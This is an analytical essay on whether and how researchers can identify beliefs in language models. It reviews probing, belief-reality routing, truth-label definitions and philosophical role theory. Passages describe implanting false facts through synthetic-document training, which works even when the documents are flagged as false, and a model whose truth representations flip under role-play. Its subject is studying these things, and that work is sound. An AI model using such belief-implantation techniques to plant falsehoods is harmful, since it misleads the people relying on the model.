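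Belief states most resemble beliefs that a model infers from clues in the prompt, such as who the user is or whether the conversation is a test. They are less like beliefs stored in the weights, such as the belief that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Experiments on belief states also test only part of the role of a belief, because a small network trained on these sequences has no goals, so no one can check whether its credence combines with a desire to produce an action. For natural language, Shai and colleagues expect the full belief state to need more dimensions than an activation has, so a model could represent it only in compressed form.

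### What later training does to a belief state

Developers train most language models further after they have learned to predict text. The small transformers that Li and colleagues trained on two hidden variables had belief states of this kind, so the researchers could calculate exactly which distinctions the later task made irrelevant. They describe three things that can happen to such a distinction:

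| Outcome | Can a probe still read it? | Do the model's choices still depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | No | No |
| Rerouted | Yes | No |
| Rescaled | Yes, though it takes up less of the activations' variation | Yes |

The case described earlier, in which a variable stayed readable but had little effect on the model's choices, was rerouting. It came from training the model on examples of correct answers. The method that preserved the dependence was reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The best policy under that penalty is:

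new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(expected reward / β)

β sets the strength of the penalty. If two answers earn the same reward, the formula multiplies both by the same factor. An original model that gave them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 will still prefer the first by three to one after training. If its preference between them depended on the second hidden variable, the trained model's preference must depend on it too.

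Without the penalty, nothing determines how the model chooses between equally good answers. The small transformers in the main experiments settled on one answer regardless of the hidden variable, while two Qwen3 models exaggerated their original preferences by a factor of ten to twenty. Li and colleagues say that most current training recipes omit the penalty. A researcher who finds a belief in a base model should therefore test again after any later training to see whether the model still uses it.

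Erasure was much rarer. It took 50,000 training steps under strong pressure to shrink all the weights, and it affected only the part of the belief state that neither the reward nor the next symbol depended on. In three pairs of Qwen models from before and after ordinary post-training, the R² for reading a belief state about an unfamiliar process changed by at most 0.05. The activations in the later layers did become concentrated in fewer directions, and someone who measured only that might have concluded that the information was gone.

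Rescaling complicates the advice to penalise the probe. Li and colleagues shrank one part of an artificial belief state to 3% of its original size and adjusted the output step to compensate. Ordinary regression still explained 95% of the variation in that part, but ridge regression, which adds a penalty, explained only 14%. An unpenalised probe is better for testing whether the information is present, but a penalised one is still more likely to find a direction that the model uses.

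### What a character believes

Stories supply a different kind of known belief, that of a character. If a prompt says that a cup is red but Anna believes it is blue, a model should answer "blue" when asked what Anna believes and "red" when asked what color the cup is. In 2024 Zhu and colleagues found that linear probes could read a character's belief from a model's activations, and that steering could change it. In work published in 2025, Bortoletto and colleagues added control tasks to check that their probes weren't simply picking up accidental patterns. They found that representations of what is true form in the earliest layers and those of the character's belief at intermediate depth. They also found that changing the prompt easily disrupted these representations.

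A model can answer many questions about characters without tracking their beliefs, for example by repeating the last colour mentioned. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) randomised the sentence order and included two colours so that this trick would fail. They then used distributed alignment search, which searches for a small set of directions such that copying the activations along them from one run into a second changes the second run's answer to match the first's.

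They found two such sets of directions, at different places in the prompt. The first, which they call the value slot, holds the colour. Copying it from a prompt about a red cup into one about a blue cup changes the answer from blue to red. Directions found using only questions about belief kept 87% to 95% of their effect when tried on questions about reality. The model seems to store "blue" in much the same way whether it is the colour Anna believes the cup to be or the actual colour.

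The second set, which they call the router, lies at the end of the question and selects which of the two colours the model reports. To show this, they took the router's activations from a prompt about another object in another colour, such as one in which Tom believes a hat is green. They copied these activations into a question that the model would normally answer with the cup's real colour. The answer changed to blue, the colour Anna believed the cup to be, and never to green. So the router passed on the instruction to report a belief, but not the colour Tom had in mind. A separate router had the opposite effect, switching the answer from the believed colour to the real one.

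Copying can work through directions that the model doesn't normally use, so Steele and colleagues also removed the routers from otherwise unchanged runs. In the OLMo model, correct answers about the character's belief fell from 96% to 0%, and correct answers about reality fell from 100% to 2%. Removing random directions had almost no effect.

The value slot also shows how a probe can mislead. A linear probe trained on the activations at the colour word distinguished words in the sentence about belief from words in the sentence about reality with perfect accuracy. But changing the slot didn't affect whether the model reported the belief or the reality. Relying on the probe alone would have meant looking for the separation between belief and reality in the wrong place.

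Some prompts didn't state Anna's belief. They said only which painter a character saw, and the model had to work out what colour the character would think the cup was. Changing who the character saw changed the answer in about 99% of cases, while adding the same kind of information to prompts that stated the belief directly changed almost nothing. Directions found with one kind of prompt worked well on the other, so inferred and stated beliefs seem to end up in the same slot. The state responds appropriately to evidence about what the character knows, which is close to what the first half of the belief role requires.

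The models' failures were less informative. In their summary of the study, Steele and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model was right only 9% of the time about what one character thinks another thinks, compared with 94% for the chat version. The base model got every answer right when a prompt led it through the reasoning, so it could evidently work out the nested belief but needed the right prompt.

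### Representing a belief without holding it

The model represents Anna as believing that the cup is blue, but this doesn't mean that the model believes it too. A historian can likewise represent the beliefs of people who thought the sun went round the earth without sharing them. Someone searching for the model's own beliefs could easily mistake Anna's belief for one of them, because the value slot is the same for both.

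The answer "red" isn't clearly the model's own belief either, because there is no cup and the model is reporting what is true in the prompt. To tell whether the state represents the model's own belief, we need to look at what else it affects. Suppose a prompt says that Anna thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the user asks where Anna would go to see the parliament and where the user should go. A state that represents Anna's belief should affect the first answer but not the second. If steering it also made the model tell the user to go to Sydney, the state would be a better candidate for the model's own belief, or for something shared between the two beliefs.

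Steele and colleagues didn't run a test like this. Their models only completed sentences with a colour or, in one check, a material, and they take no position on whether the states they found meet Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions. Their method applies more widely than their result. Many searches for belief look only at the activations of the statement itself, but in these models the difference between a character's belief and reality took effect only when the model processed the question.

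### Facts that researchers implant

Researchers can test for a model's own beliefs by first trying to implant one. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant 24 false facts, one at a time, in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. They compared three methods: putting a persuasive statement of the fact in the prompt, editing the weights of the layers associated with it, and training the model on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook chapters, that took the fact for granted. An implanted falsehood, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, also makes what the model believes differ from what is true.

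Slocum and colleagues first measured generality, meaning whether the model uses the fact when the question doesn't mention it. They asked for code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Prompting and document training usually made the model answer as if the fact were true, while weight editing mostly failed. Document training could also change answers about distantly related topics. For example, a model trained on documents saying that gravity follows an inverse cube law changed its estimate of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars.

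They then tested how robust the implanted belief was. They told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to find the mistakes in a text that assumed the implanted fact, and had another model argue against the fact for four turns. The prompted model often gave the fact up. The model trained on documents usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model, except when the fact was absurd. In further tests on Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning made little difference, and the model rarely reversed its position partway through.

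These tests sometimes gave conflicting results for the same model. The model trained on inverse cube gravity used that law to solve physics problems but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A researcher who had run only one of the tests would have been confident about whether the model believed the law, but the conclusion would have depended on the test. Another language model judged the answers and discarded the ambiguous ones, so the reported rates may also make the beliefs look more definite than they were.

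When Slocum and colleagues trained the model on paraphrases of a single description instead of diverse documents, it did about as well on direct questions but much worse on indirect ones.

### Probing the implanted facts

Slocum and colleagues trained a standard truth probe on 200 true and false statements about unrelated subjects, then applied it to the implanted falsehoods. They counted the training as successful if the probe marked the implanted falsehood as true and the real fact as false. Document training succeeded for most of the falsehoods, but not the most absurd ones. This is encouraging for truth probes, because the probe's output matched what the researchers had taught the model rather than what is true.

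The probe gave similar results for facts in the prompt, even though the model would abandon them after a little pressure. The probe may therefore respond to whatever the model is treating as true at the moment, which is closer to acceptance than to belief. When the researchers added the warning about false training to the prompt, the probe's readings fell more for prompted facts than for trained ones. Comparing readings with and without a challenge thus helped separate firm beliefs from temporary ones, which a single reading couldn't do.

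They also tried a stricter test. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then trained what they call adversarial probes to separate true from false across these and 20 further subjects. Each time they left out one subject and tested the probe on it. If the model represented an implanted fact exactly as it represents the facts it learned normally, no probe of this kind should have been able to pick it out. For document training, the result depended on how plausible the fact was:

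| Kind of false fact | Example | Could the probe tell it from a true one? |
|---|---|---|
| News from after the model's original training | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | No, for every fact tested |
| Earlier news that contradicts the original training | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down the LIV tour in 2022 | Not for three of the five facts |
| Subtle technical errors | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Yes |
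| Absurdities | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

The first row is the least surprising, since the model had no contrary belief and often found the false version plausible before training. The second is more impressive because the model had to replace something it had learned.

A probe might pick out a fact that the model believes, just as a person can remember learning something from an odd source and still believe it. The synthetic documents used words like "surprising" and "unexpected" far more often than web pages do, and part of the probe's direction seemed to register how normal a statement was. Another part responded to hypothetical scenarios. Including true implanted facts in the training data was a good control because it stopped the probe from simply detecting synthetic text. Without them, the probe caught more of the false news stories. But if the false documents contained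 more expressions of surprise than the true ones, the control would not have removed that difference.

The implanted facts are an imperfect reference for checking measures of belief. The researchers know what they trained the model on, but whether the model came to believe it is part of what they are testing. When all the measures agree, as they largely do for plausible facts, the simplest conclusion is that the training worked and the measures detected the belief. For absurd facts, the model's behaviour is inconsistent and probes can distinguish the implanted facts from true ones, which fits a weak belief or none.

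In further experiments, Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. When asked directly, the models could easily recognise such documents as untrustworthy, but training on them still implanted the plausible facts almost as well as without the notice. A sensible reader would have ignored the documents, so if beliefs must respond properly to evidence, these states fall short in how they arise, although they guide answers much as other beliefs do. The same may be true of beliefs from the original training, if models also take in claims during that training without weighing their sources.

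The researchers did prevent the belief from forming when they trained the model on conversations that included a statement that the fact was false and an instruction to pretend it was true. Once they removed these instructions, the model no longer asserted the fact. The other kind of training repeated the same falsehood but changed the model's ordinary answers.

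## When the belief can be defined in several ways

The claims that Slocum and colleagues implanted were plainly false, but many statements are harder to classify. "Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean" is about the undersea town in the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*. It could count as true because the show puts the town there, as false because no such town exists, or as neither because it isn't about the real world. A researcher who trains a truth probe on such statements has to choose how to label them, and the choice may also change how the probe classifies ordinary facts.

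### Cases that a definition leaves open

Researchers disagree about how to classify statements about fiction. Ying and colleagues included fiction among their five kinds of truth, so they labelled "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" true. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) distinguishes factuality (agreement with knowledge about the world) from contextual truthfulness (which can include agreement with a fictional source).

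Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, start from what the model has learned, which they call K. With two thresholds, ζ and ξ, a claim P is:

- true if support(P | K) ≥ ζ
- false if support(not-P | K) ≥ ξ
- neither if both fall short

The thresholds for counting a claim as true or false are not fixed, and the choice matters whenever a model is unsure. Suppose a model's support is 0.7 for a claim and 0.3 for its negation. The claim counts as true if both thresholds are 0.6, as neither true nor false if both are 0.8, and as both true and false if both are 0.3.

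Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also reject the assumption that a model's support for a claim and its support for the negation must add up to 1, because the model may have almost no support for either if the claim is about something it has never come across. That seems right if support means evidence. But Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence condition requires credences in a claim and its negation to add up to 1. The two views are compatible if we say that the model has a credence of about 0.5 in each and hardly any evidence for either.

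Here is how three definitions would treat some awkward cases:

| Statement | Agrees with the real world | Agrees with its own context | Has support in what the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean | No (false or neither) | Yes | Probably, from texts about the show |
| The city of Staakess is located in Marbate (both names invented) | No (false or neither) | There is no context | No |
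| Canberra is a big city | Depends where "big" begins | Depends on the conversation | Some, on both sides |
| Humans have free will | Disputed | Depends on the text | A lot, on both sides |

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* requires sentences to be sensible and unambiguous, which excludes statements like the one about Canberra. This makes the labels cleaner, but a probe will still score a vague statement, and its training doesn't establish how to interpret that score.

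The statements about Staakess and free will could both count as "neither", although the model has read a great deal about free will and nothing about Staakess. In the coin-toss experiments, models with the same estimate could respond very differently to new evidence, depending on how they had received the earlier evidence. Looking for a single "neither" state may therefore be a mistake.

Even an ordinary false statement can be a problem, because a model may have no belief about it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that a model that had never read about Bissau would have no view on "The city of Bissau is in Congo," although anyone can check on a map that it is false.

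One study let true-or-false probes abstain by using conformal prediction, which turns a probe's score into a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. A statement counted as neither true nor false unless the set contained exactly one label. The probes still confidently classified many statements about invented names as true or false. Probes trained with "neither" as a third class did much better, which is unsurprising because their training data included examples of that class.

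It is less clear whether the third class helps find a state the model uses. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad steered models before the last part of a statement and measured how much more the probability of the correct ending changed than the probability of a random one. Steering along the direction from their three-way probe, sAwMIL, had an effect of 0.44 on their standardised scale, compared with 0.16 for the mean-difference probe. But a probe with separate truth and polarity directions reached 0.41, although it was trained only on true and false statements.

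### Five ways to label the same data

When a belief can be defined in several ways, a researcher can change the definition and see how many of the probe's classifications change. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) did this for sixteen open models in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*. An expanded version from January 2026 added a test with prompts and named the framework P-StaT (Perturbation Stability of Truth). The models had about 3 to 15 billion parameters and came out in 2024, so they are small and old by current standards.

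The statements were about where cities are, which conditions drugs treat, and what words mean. Besides true and false statements, Dies and colleagues included two kinds that they classed as neither. Synthetic statements used names that a program generated to resemble real ones. The researchers searched databases and the web and removed any names that already existed. Fictional statements came from books, films and games, and included words from invented languages such as Dothraki and Na'vi.

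Synthetic and fictional statements don't clearly belong together under Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's definition. A synthetic statement is neither true nor false because the model has learned nothing about it. The statement about Bikini Bottom counts as neither because the town isn't real, even though a model may have learned a lot about it.

For each model and domain, Dies and colleagues trained a sAwMIL probe to separate "true" from "not true". They then retrained it on the same activations with different labels:

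| Condition | What the probe learns to call true |
|---|---|
| Baseline | True statements about the real world |
| Synthetic | Those, plus all statements about invented names |
| Fictional | Those, plus all statements about fiction |
| Fictional (T) | Those, plus statements that are right within the fiction, such as "Smallville is located in Kansas" |
| Noise | Those, plus random numbers with the same averages and spread as real activations |

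For the ordinary true statements in the test set, they called it a retraction when the probe classified a statement as true at baseline but not after retraining. They called the opposite change an expansion.

Suppose the probe accepts 900 of 1,000 true statements under the first definition. Under the second, it accepts 680 of those 900 and 30 others. The 220 retractions are 24% of the statements it originally accepted, but 22% of all 1,000. Comparing only the totals, 900 and 710, would show a drop of 190 but not that 250 verdicts had changed.

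Dies and colleagues divide by all the true statements, including those that the probe rejected from the start. In the domain of word meanings, there were 9,888 verdicts on true statements across the sixteen models, and the baseline probes accepted 6,915. Relabelling the synthetic statements led to 3,233 retractions. That is the 32.7% they report, but it is 46.8% of the statements the probes had originally accepted. The table gives retractions as a share of all true statements:

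| Domain | Synthetic | Fictional | Fictional (T) | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 2.1% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| Drugs and conditions | 4.5% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Word meanings | 32.7% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 2.6% |

The largest effect comes almost entirely from one domain and one condition. In the other two domains, the synthetic condition produced more expansions than retractions (2.7% for cities and 7.7% for drugs), so the retrained probes identified slightly more of the true statements than before.

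Dies and colleagues also tested the same change of definition without a probe, by adding a passage to the prompt and then asking the model to judge the statements. Retractions reached 36.3%, again with synthetic statements. This test had no noise condition, because random activations can't be written into a prompt.

### Why invented names matter more than familiar fiction

The model's activations for synthetic statements are similar to those for true statements. Dies and colleagues measured how far apart the groups of activations were with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one group would have to move, on average, to match the other. For cities, true statements were 0.40 from false ones, 0.58 from synthetic ones and 2.28 from fictional ones. The order was the same in the other domains.

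Wording doesn't fully explain this. Fictional statements about cities, such as "Brigadoon is located in Scotland", were worded much like real ones, yet their activations were far from those of the real ones. Dies and colleagues think the difference comes from familiarity. The models have probably read about Brigadoon many times in discussions of fiction, so they represent it as fiction. They have never read about Staakess, and a sentence that puts it in Marbate resembles any other sentence about an obscure town.

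A two-number example shows why a nearby group would change the probe more. Put a typical true statement at (2, 0), a false one at (0, 0) and a synthetic one at (0, 1). At baseline, sAwMIL's widest-gap boundary is halfway between true and false, so the probe accepts a statement (x, y) if:

x > 1

If the synthetic statement now counts as true, the widest gap is at a slanted boundary:

x + 2y > 1

A less typical true statement at (1.4, −0.3) passes the first test but scores only 0.8 on the second, so the probe retracts it. Now replace the synthetic statement with a fictional one much further away, at (0, 9). Calling that one true gives:

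x + (2/9)y > 1

The same statement scores about 1.33 and stays true. A distant group is so easy to include that the boundary hardly has to turn.

The number of relabelled statements probably matters too. P-StaT uses datasets published by Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, in which the word-meanings domain has 3,500 synthetic statements and 2,520 true ones. Relabelling the synthetic statements as true would make them 58% of the "true" class, compared with 39% for cities and 25% for drugs. This could explain part of the large effect for word meanings, but not why drugs had more retractions than cities. Dies and colleagues attribute the differences between domains to training, since models have read a lot of consistent text about geography, while the meanings of words depend more on usage.

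### A change in the probe or in the model

In the experiments with probes, the model was never given the new definition of truth. It processed the same statements and produced the same activations in all five conditions, and only the probe changed. The results therefore can't show that models give up a third of their beliefs about word meanings when the definition changes.

The result depends on the kind of probe as well as on the arrangement of the activations, which limits what a probe can do. Dies and colleagues argue that because the activations stayed fixed, the changes reveal real weaknesses in how the model separates true from untrue. But when they repeated the experiment on the same models and statements with a mean-difference probe, the synthetic condition produced fewer retractions than the fictional one, reversing the earlier order. The retraction rates for cities, drugs and word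 meanings were 0.5%, 3.0% and 2.3% in the synthetic condition, and 23.8%, 46.7% and 16.8% in the fictional condition.

They consider this an artefact of the mean-difference probe, with good reason. That probe relies on averages, which a distant group can shift a lot. Suppose true statements average 2 on some scale and the others average 0, so the threshold is 1. If fictional statements averaging 10 then made up a fifth of the "true" class, its average would rise to 3.6. Even if the other average stayed at 0, the threshold would rise to 1.8, and the probe would retract a true statement at 1.5. But sAwMIL is sensitive to groups near the boundary. It may still be the better probe, because it was more accurate and transferred better in Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's tests, but we can't treat its retractions as changes in the model's beliefs.

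The noise condition partly addresses this worry. If adding any extra examples to the "true" class caused many retractions, noise should have caused many too. For word meanings, the retraction rate was 2.6% with noise and 32.7% with synthetic statements, so the content or position of the synthetic statements must matter. For cities, however, the rates were 1.8% and 2.1%, so very little of the effect is specific to invented names.

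Noise is also an imperfect match for the synthetic statements. In every domain, it lay further from the true statements than the synthetic ones did. Dies and colleagues added a tenth as many noise examples as there were statements in the dataset, which for word meanings is at most about a third of the number of synthetic statements. A closer control would relabel a group as large as the synthetic statements and equally far from the true ones. Researchers should also retrain the baseline probe on different random samples without changing the labels. If this alone flips 2% of the verdicts, a retraction rate of 2.1% is not evidence that the probe is sensitive to the definition.

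The experiment with prompts avoids the problem with the probe altogether, because the model's own answers changed when its input changed. Synthetic statements caused the most retractions in both experiments, which is the best evidence that the effect isn't only in the probe.

Still, the model may not have been responding to the new definition. Xu, Zhao and colleagues found in *Illusions of Confidence?* that mild interference from the context could quickly disrupt a model's answers, even on facts it had answered with perfect consistency. A passage full of strange names might have this effect whatever definition of truth it gave. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that models tend to overuse one label when classifying statements, so the passage could simply have made the model more likely to answer "not true".

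Both possibilities are easy to test. A researcher could add a passage of the same length that mentions the same names without calling anything true, and check whether the model also changes its verdicts on false statements. It would also help to measure each belief's robustness beforehand, as Xu and colleagues do by checking whether the model's answers to closely related questions are consistent. If most retractions involved facts that had scored poorly on that test, the new definition would have exposed weak beliefs rather than overturned strong ones. A later version of the P-StaT study, with 21 models, offers some support for this, since the retracted statements were often ambiguous, technical or obscure.

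The two experiments also gave opposite results for base and chat models. Base models tended to have more retractions with probes, but chat models had more with prompts. If both experiments measured how firmly a model holds its beliefs, we would expect the same models to have more retractions in both. Chat models may retract more in the prompt experiment because they are better at following the passage in the prompt, rather than because their beliefs are weaker.

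Dies and colleagues relate their work to P-stability, an idea from the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb. Roughly, a belief is stable if its probability would stay above 0.5 after the believer learned anything compatible with it. The belief that your lottery ticket will lose fails this test, however probable it is, because learning that the winner is either you or Ann would reduce its probability to 0.5. This is a useful standard for belief, but relabelling statements for a probe doesn't test it, because relabelling gives the model no new information. Prompts come closer to testing it, but a passage about Staakess is no evidence about whether Riga is in Latvia, so it shouldn't change a rational reader's belief about Riga.

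### Reporting what holds under every acceptable definition

A researcher who can't settle on one definition can still draw conclusions that don't depend on the choice:

1. List the acceptable definitions before training any probes, and write down how each one labels the open cases.
2. Train a new probe under each definition, keeping the model, the statements and the split between training and test data the same.
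3. Report the verdicts that hold under all of them.
4. Where the definitions lead to different verdicts, make a narrower claim that says which definition it relies on.

Philosophers have a similar approach to vague words, called supervaluationism. It counts "Canberra is a big city" as true only if the sentence is true under every reasonable way of drawing the line between big and not big. "Tokyo is a big city" clearly meets this standard.

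The list of definitions has to be selective, because any verdict would fail under a strange enough definition. At a minimum, somebody should be able to hold each definition consistently. P-StaT's synthetic condition probably fails this test, because its statements come in plain and negated forms, so it can count as true both that Staakess is in Marbate and that it isn't. The fictional condition has the same problem, since it counts both "Smallville is located in Virginia" and "Smallville is located in Kansas" as true. The noise condition isn't a definition of truth at all. These conditions are useful for testing how easily a probe is disturbed, but they don't represent real disagreements about what truth is.

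The remaining comparison is between the baseline and Fictional (T), which is close to the definition that Ying and colleagues use. Of the true statements that the sAwMIL probes accepted at baseline, they still accepted 99.6% for cities, 99.3% for drugs and 98.3% for word meanings after the relabelling. Researchers disagree about whether truth in fiction counts as truth, but the choice makes almost no difference to how these probes classify ordinary facts. This is much more reassuring than the 32.7% result.

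It also fits with Ying and colleagues' finding that probes trained on fiction worked well on empirical facts, and vice versa. Fictional activations lie far from factual ones, but true and false claims can still separate along the same direction in both groups. For example, if true and false facts are at (0, 1) and (0, −1), and true and false claims about fiction are at (9, 1) and (9, −1), the second number separates both pairs. The overlap isn't complete, though. When Ying and colleagues erased the information that separated true from false for one of their five kinds of truth, new probes for the other kinds remained perfect on their own data, but some failed on kinds they had previously transferred to. A researcher who includes fiction in the definition is therefore looking for something that overlaps with factual truth but may not be identical to it.

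Requiring agreement under many definitions rejects some verdicts by chance. If each retraining flipped 2% of the accepted verdicts at random, only about 82% would survive ten retrainings (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82), even if the definitions made no difference. The right baseline is the agreement among ten probes trained under a single definition on different samples. Each probe should also be accurate by its own definition. If a probe can't learn the labels that a definition gives it, its disagreement with the others is evidence of a poor probe rather than of a difference between the definitions.

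The same rule applies to tests of whether the model uses a representation. Suppose probes trained under two definitions both classify "Riga is in Latvia" as true, but steering along the first probe's direction changes where the model tells a traveller to go, while steering along the second's has no effect. The researcher should then report that the model represents the statement as true under both definitions, but that there is evidence of use only for the first.

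Researchers can often narrow a claim by adding the missing context. For example, they could report that a model represents Bikini Bottom as being in the Pacific Ocean in the show, instead of reporting that the model believes the town is there. The narrower claim can be true however we classify fiction. Researchers can test it as they would test Anna's belief about Sydney, by checking whether the state affects answers about the show but not advice to someone planning to sail across the Pacific.

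## When no single state fits the definition

A definition of belief can settle how to label every statement and still fail to pick out a state in the model, because several states fit it or none does. This possibility leads to an argument against the whole search:

1. A role identifies a state only if exactly one state plays it.
2. In a language model, either several states play the belief role, as researchers usually write it, or none does.
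3. So a search based on that role doesn't identify anything.

Models may still have beliefs, but a researcher who says "this state is the model's belief" hasn't yet identified anything, however accurate the probe is.

### Where the first premise comes from

The first premise comes from an account of how new words get their meaning. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, Lewis (1972) imagines a detective telling a houseful of guests that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body. The guests have never heard of X, Y or Z, but each has a role in the detective's story. For example, Y set a time bomb in the attic, and X fired three shots into the study. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard and of nobody else, it follows that X is Plum, without the guests having to decide this. Lewis thought that words for mental states get their meaning in the same way, from common-sense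 claims about the mind.

If T[x] is the story with its new names replaced by variables, the definition of the names t is:

t = the x such that T[x]

The word "the" requires exactly one solution. If the story were also true of Green, White and Scarlet, Lewis would be inclined to say that "X" named nobody, because "there is no such thing as the occupant of a doubly occupied role". The name would fail like "the moon of Mars", since Mars has two moons. If the story were true of nobody, it would fail like "the moon of Venus", since Venus has none.

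Lewis also allowed for mistakes. If the detective says that Y went to the attic at 11:17 when it was really 11:37, the story is strictly true of nobody, but we still know who Y is. A name refers to whatever comes closest to fitting the story, provided that there is only one such candidate and it comes close enough. For mental states, Lewis required only that most of the common-sense claims be true. The first premise should therefore say that a role identifies a state only if one state fits it best and fits it well enough.

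Allowing an imperfect fit doesn't always single out one state. Suppose one state in a model is accurate, coherent and uniform, but the model doesn't use it. Another is accurate, coherent and used, but works for only one subject. If we require all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions, neither state qualifies, and if we require any three, both do. Lewis described this trade-off in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970). A stronger theory is less likely to fit several things but more likely to fit nothing.

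In that earlier paper he defended the demand that a single state play the belief role by arguing that scientists can reasonably hope to meet it. He added that we should relax the demand if it proved too high. Someone convinced that several states will always play the role could therefore reject the first premise instead of giving up the search. Whether they need to depends on the second premise, and there are five main reasons to believe it.

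### Belief or acceptance

Belief isn't the only attitude that fits the role usually assigned to it. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that current probes can't rule out that a model merely accepts claims without believing them. Like beliefs, acceptances affect what the model outputs, can concern any subject, and must be somewhat consistent with one another. If the model mostly accepts true claims, its acceptances will also be mostly accurate.

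According to Friedman and Duede, philosophers tell the two apart by changing the circumstances. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, whereas acceptances vary with the practical stakes. Imagine a coding agent that has to decide whether to delete some old files. The proposition is that the backup is complete, and the researcher has a probe that seems to read the agent's attitude to it. The researcher keeps the probe fixed and changes one thing at a time:

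| Change to the prompt | Reading if the state is a belief | Reading if the state is an acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| The backup log stays the same, but the files become irreplaceable | Stays the same | Falls |
| The files stay the same, but the log now reports a failed check | Falls | May stay the same if little depends on the files |
| Nothing changes except that the user says to treat the backup as complete for a rehearsal | Stays the same | Rises |

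An agent that deletes the files when the stakes are low but keeps them when the stakes are high may have stopped accepting that the backup is complete, or its credence may have stayed the same. Suppose that deleting the files gains 1 point if the backup is complete and loses L points if it isn't. Deleting then has a positive expected value when the agent's credence that the backup is complete is above L/(1 + L), which is 0.8 when L is 4 and 0.99 when L is 99. An agent with a steady credence of 0.95 would therefore delete the files in the first case and keep them in the second. To tell the two explanations apart, the researcher has to check whether the probe's reading, or the probability the agent states, also changed.

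Friedman and Duede doubt that anyone could easily design a dataset on which a probe could distinguish belief from acceptance. They recommend first studying behaviour in conversations that vary the model's instructions, the type of request, the available tools and how much of the earlier conversation the model can see. They are right that a probe trained and tested on plain true and false sentences can't make the distinction, since belief and acceptance will nearly always agree on such sentences. But the backup experiment seems feasible, because it needs varied stakes only in the test data.

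A probe might respond to alarming words rather than to the stakes, so as a control the researcher should also try the same warning about files that the agent isn't going to delete. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) also points out that models readily treat descriptions of a situation as instructions to role-play. A prompt saying that a hospital depends on the files might lead the model to write like a worried assistant without changing its estimate of anything.

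If the experiment found two states, one for each column of the table, adding a clause about stakes to the definition of belief would solve the problem. If it found one state that changed with both evidence and stakes, that state would fit neither definition properly. Some philosophers would still call it a belief, because they hold that high stakes can stop a person from believing something. Slocum and colleagues' results with false claims in the prompt are already tentative evidence that ordinary truth probes partly detect acceptance.

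### Beliefs that change with the conversation

On another view, beliefs are fragmented, so a person can have one set of beliefs in one context and a conflicting set in another. For example, someone might turn correctly at a junction every day but tell a visitor to turn the wrong way. If a model's beliefs were like this, no single state would represent its belief about a proposition in every context.

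There is some evidence of such changes in Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions followed by each possible answer, and trained a probe to separate factual answers from non-factual ones. They then measured how well the probe separated them at different points in a conversation:

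margin = Σ [score(factual answer) − score(other answer)]

A negative margin means the probe rates the wrong answers as more factual. This happened when a user declared it "opposite day" and two example questions received reversed answers. The direction may have tracked the expected answer rather than factuality, so Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day prompts to the probe's training data to find a direction that kept its meaning.

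The new direction still reversed in longer conversations. In one, the assistant talked about its own consciousness. In another, it explained the spiritual power of chakras and ended up describing itself as a god. After these conversations, the margin stayed positive for general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, but became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation. The accuracy of the model's own answers also fell, from 99% to 95% on general questions and from 78% to 0% on questions about chakras. The questions about consciousness are weaker evidence, because nobody knows for certain whether "no" is the right answer to "Do you experience qualia?"

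Another model had written the chakras conversation, and Lampinen and colleagues replayed it to Gemma. When they instead gave Gemma a science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin hardly changed, so it seems to matter whether the conversation gives the model a role. In a scripted argument between two copies of a language model about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth as Gemma took each side.

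Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play, not a change in what the model believes. That seems right, or at least better than the alternative, because neither side had received evidence that would justify reversing its view at every turn. A defender of fragmentation could reply that each role is a context with its own beliefs. One way to decide would be to end the role-play and ask for advice about chest pain. If the model immediately returned to ordinary medicine without any new evidence about chakras, the reversed reading probably belonged to the role. The researchers tried something similar by adding an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier claims, and the margin moved partway back.

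The study covers only a few conversations. The researchers recorded activations after the answer, so the main results can't show that the direction influenced it. Asking the question might also have changed the role the model was playing. In separate experiments, steering sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation, so a vector tested at the start could push the model the wrong way later.

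This only partly supports the second premise. One direction kept its meaning throughout for general facts, so a single state might still fit the definition there, but the direction's meaning changed for topics affected by the role.

### Whose belief it is

Two copies of a model arguing with each other about consciousness seem to have contradictory beliefs only if we attribute both beliefs to the same individual. Lewis noted that different physical states might play the same mental role in different species or in different people. "The occupant of the role" therefore means the state that plays the role in a particular individual. If we count each copy as a separate individual, each can have exactly one belief on the question.

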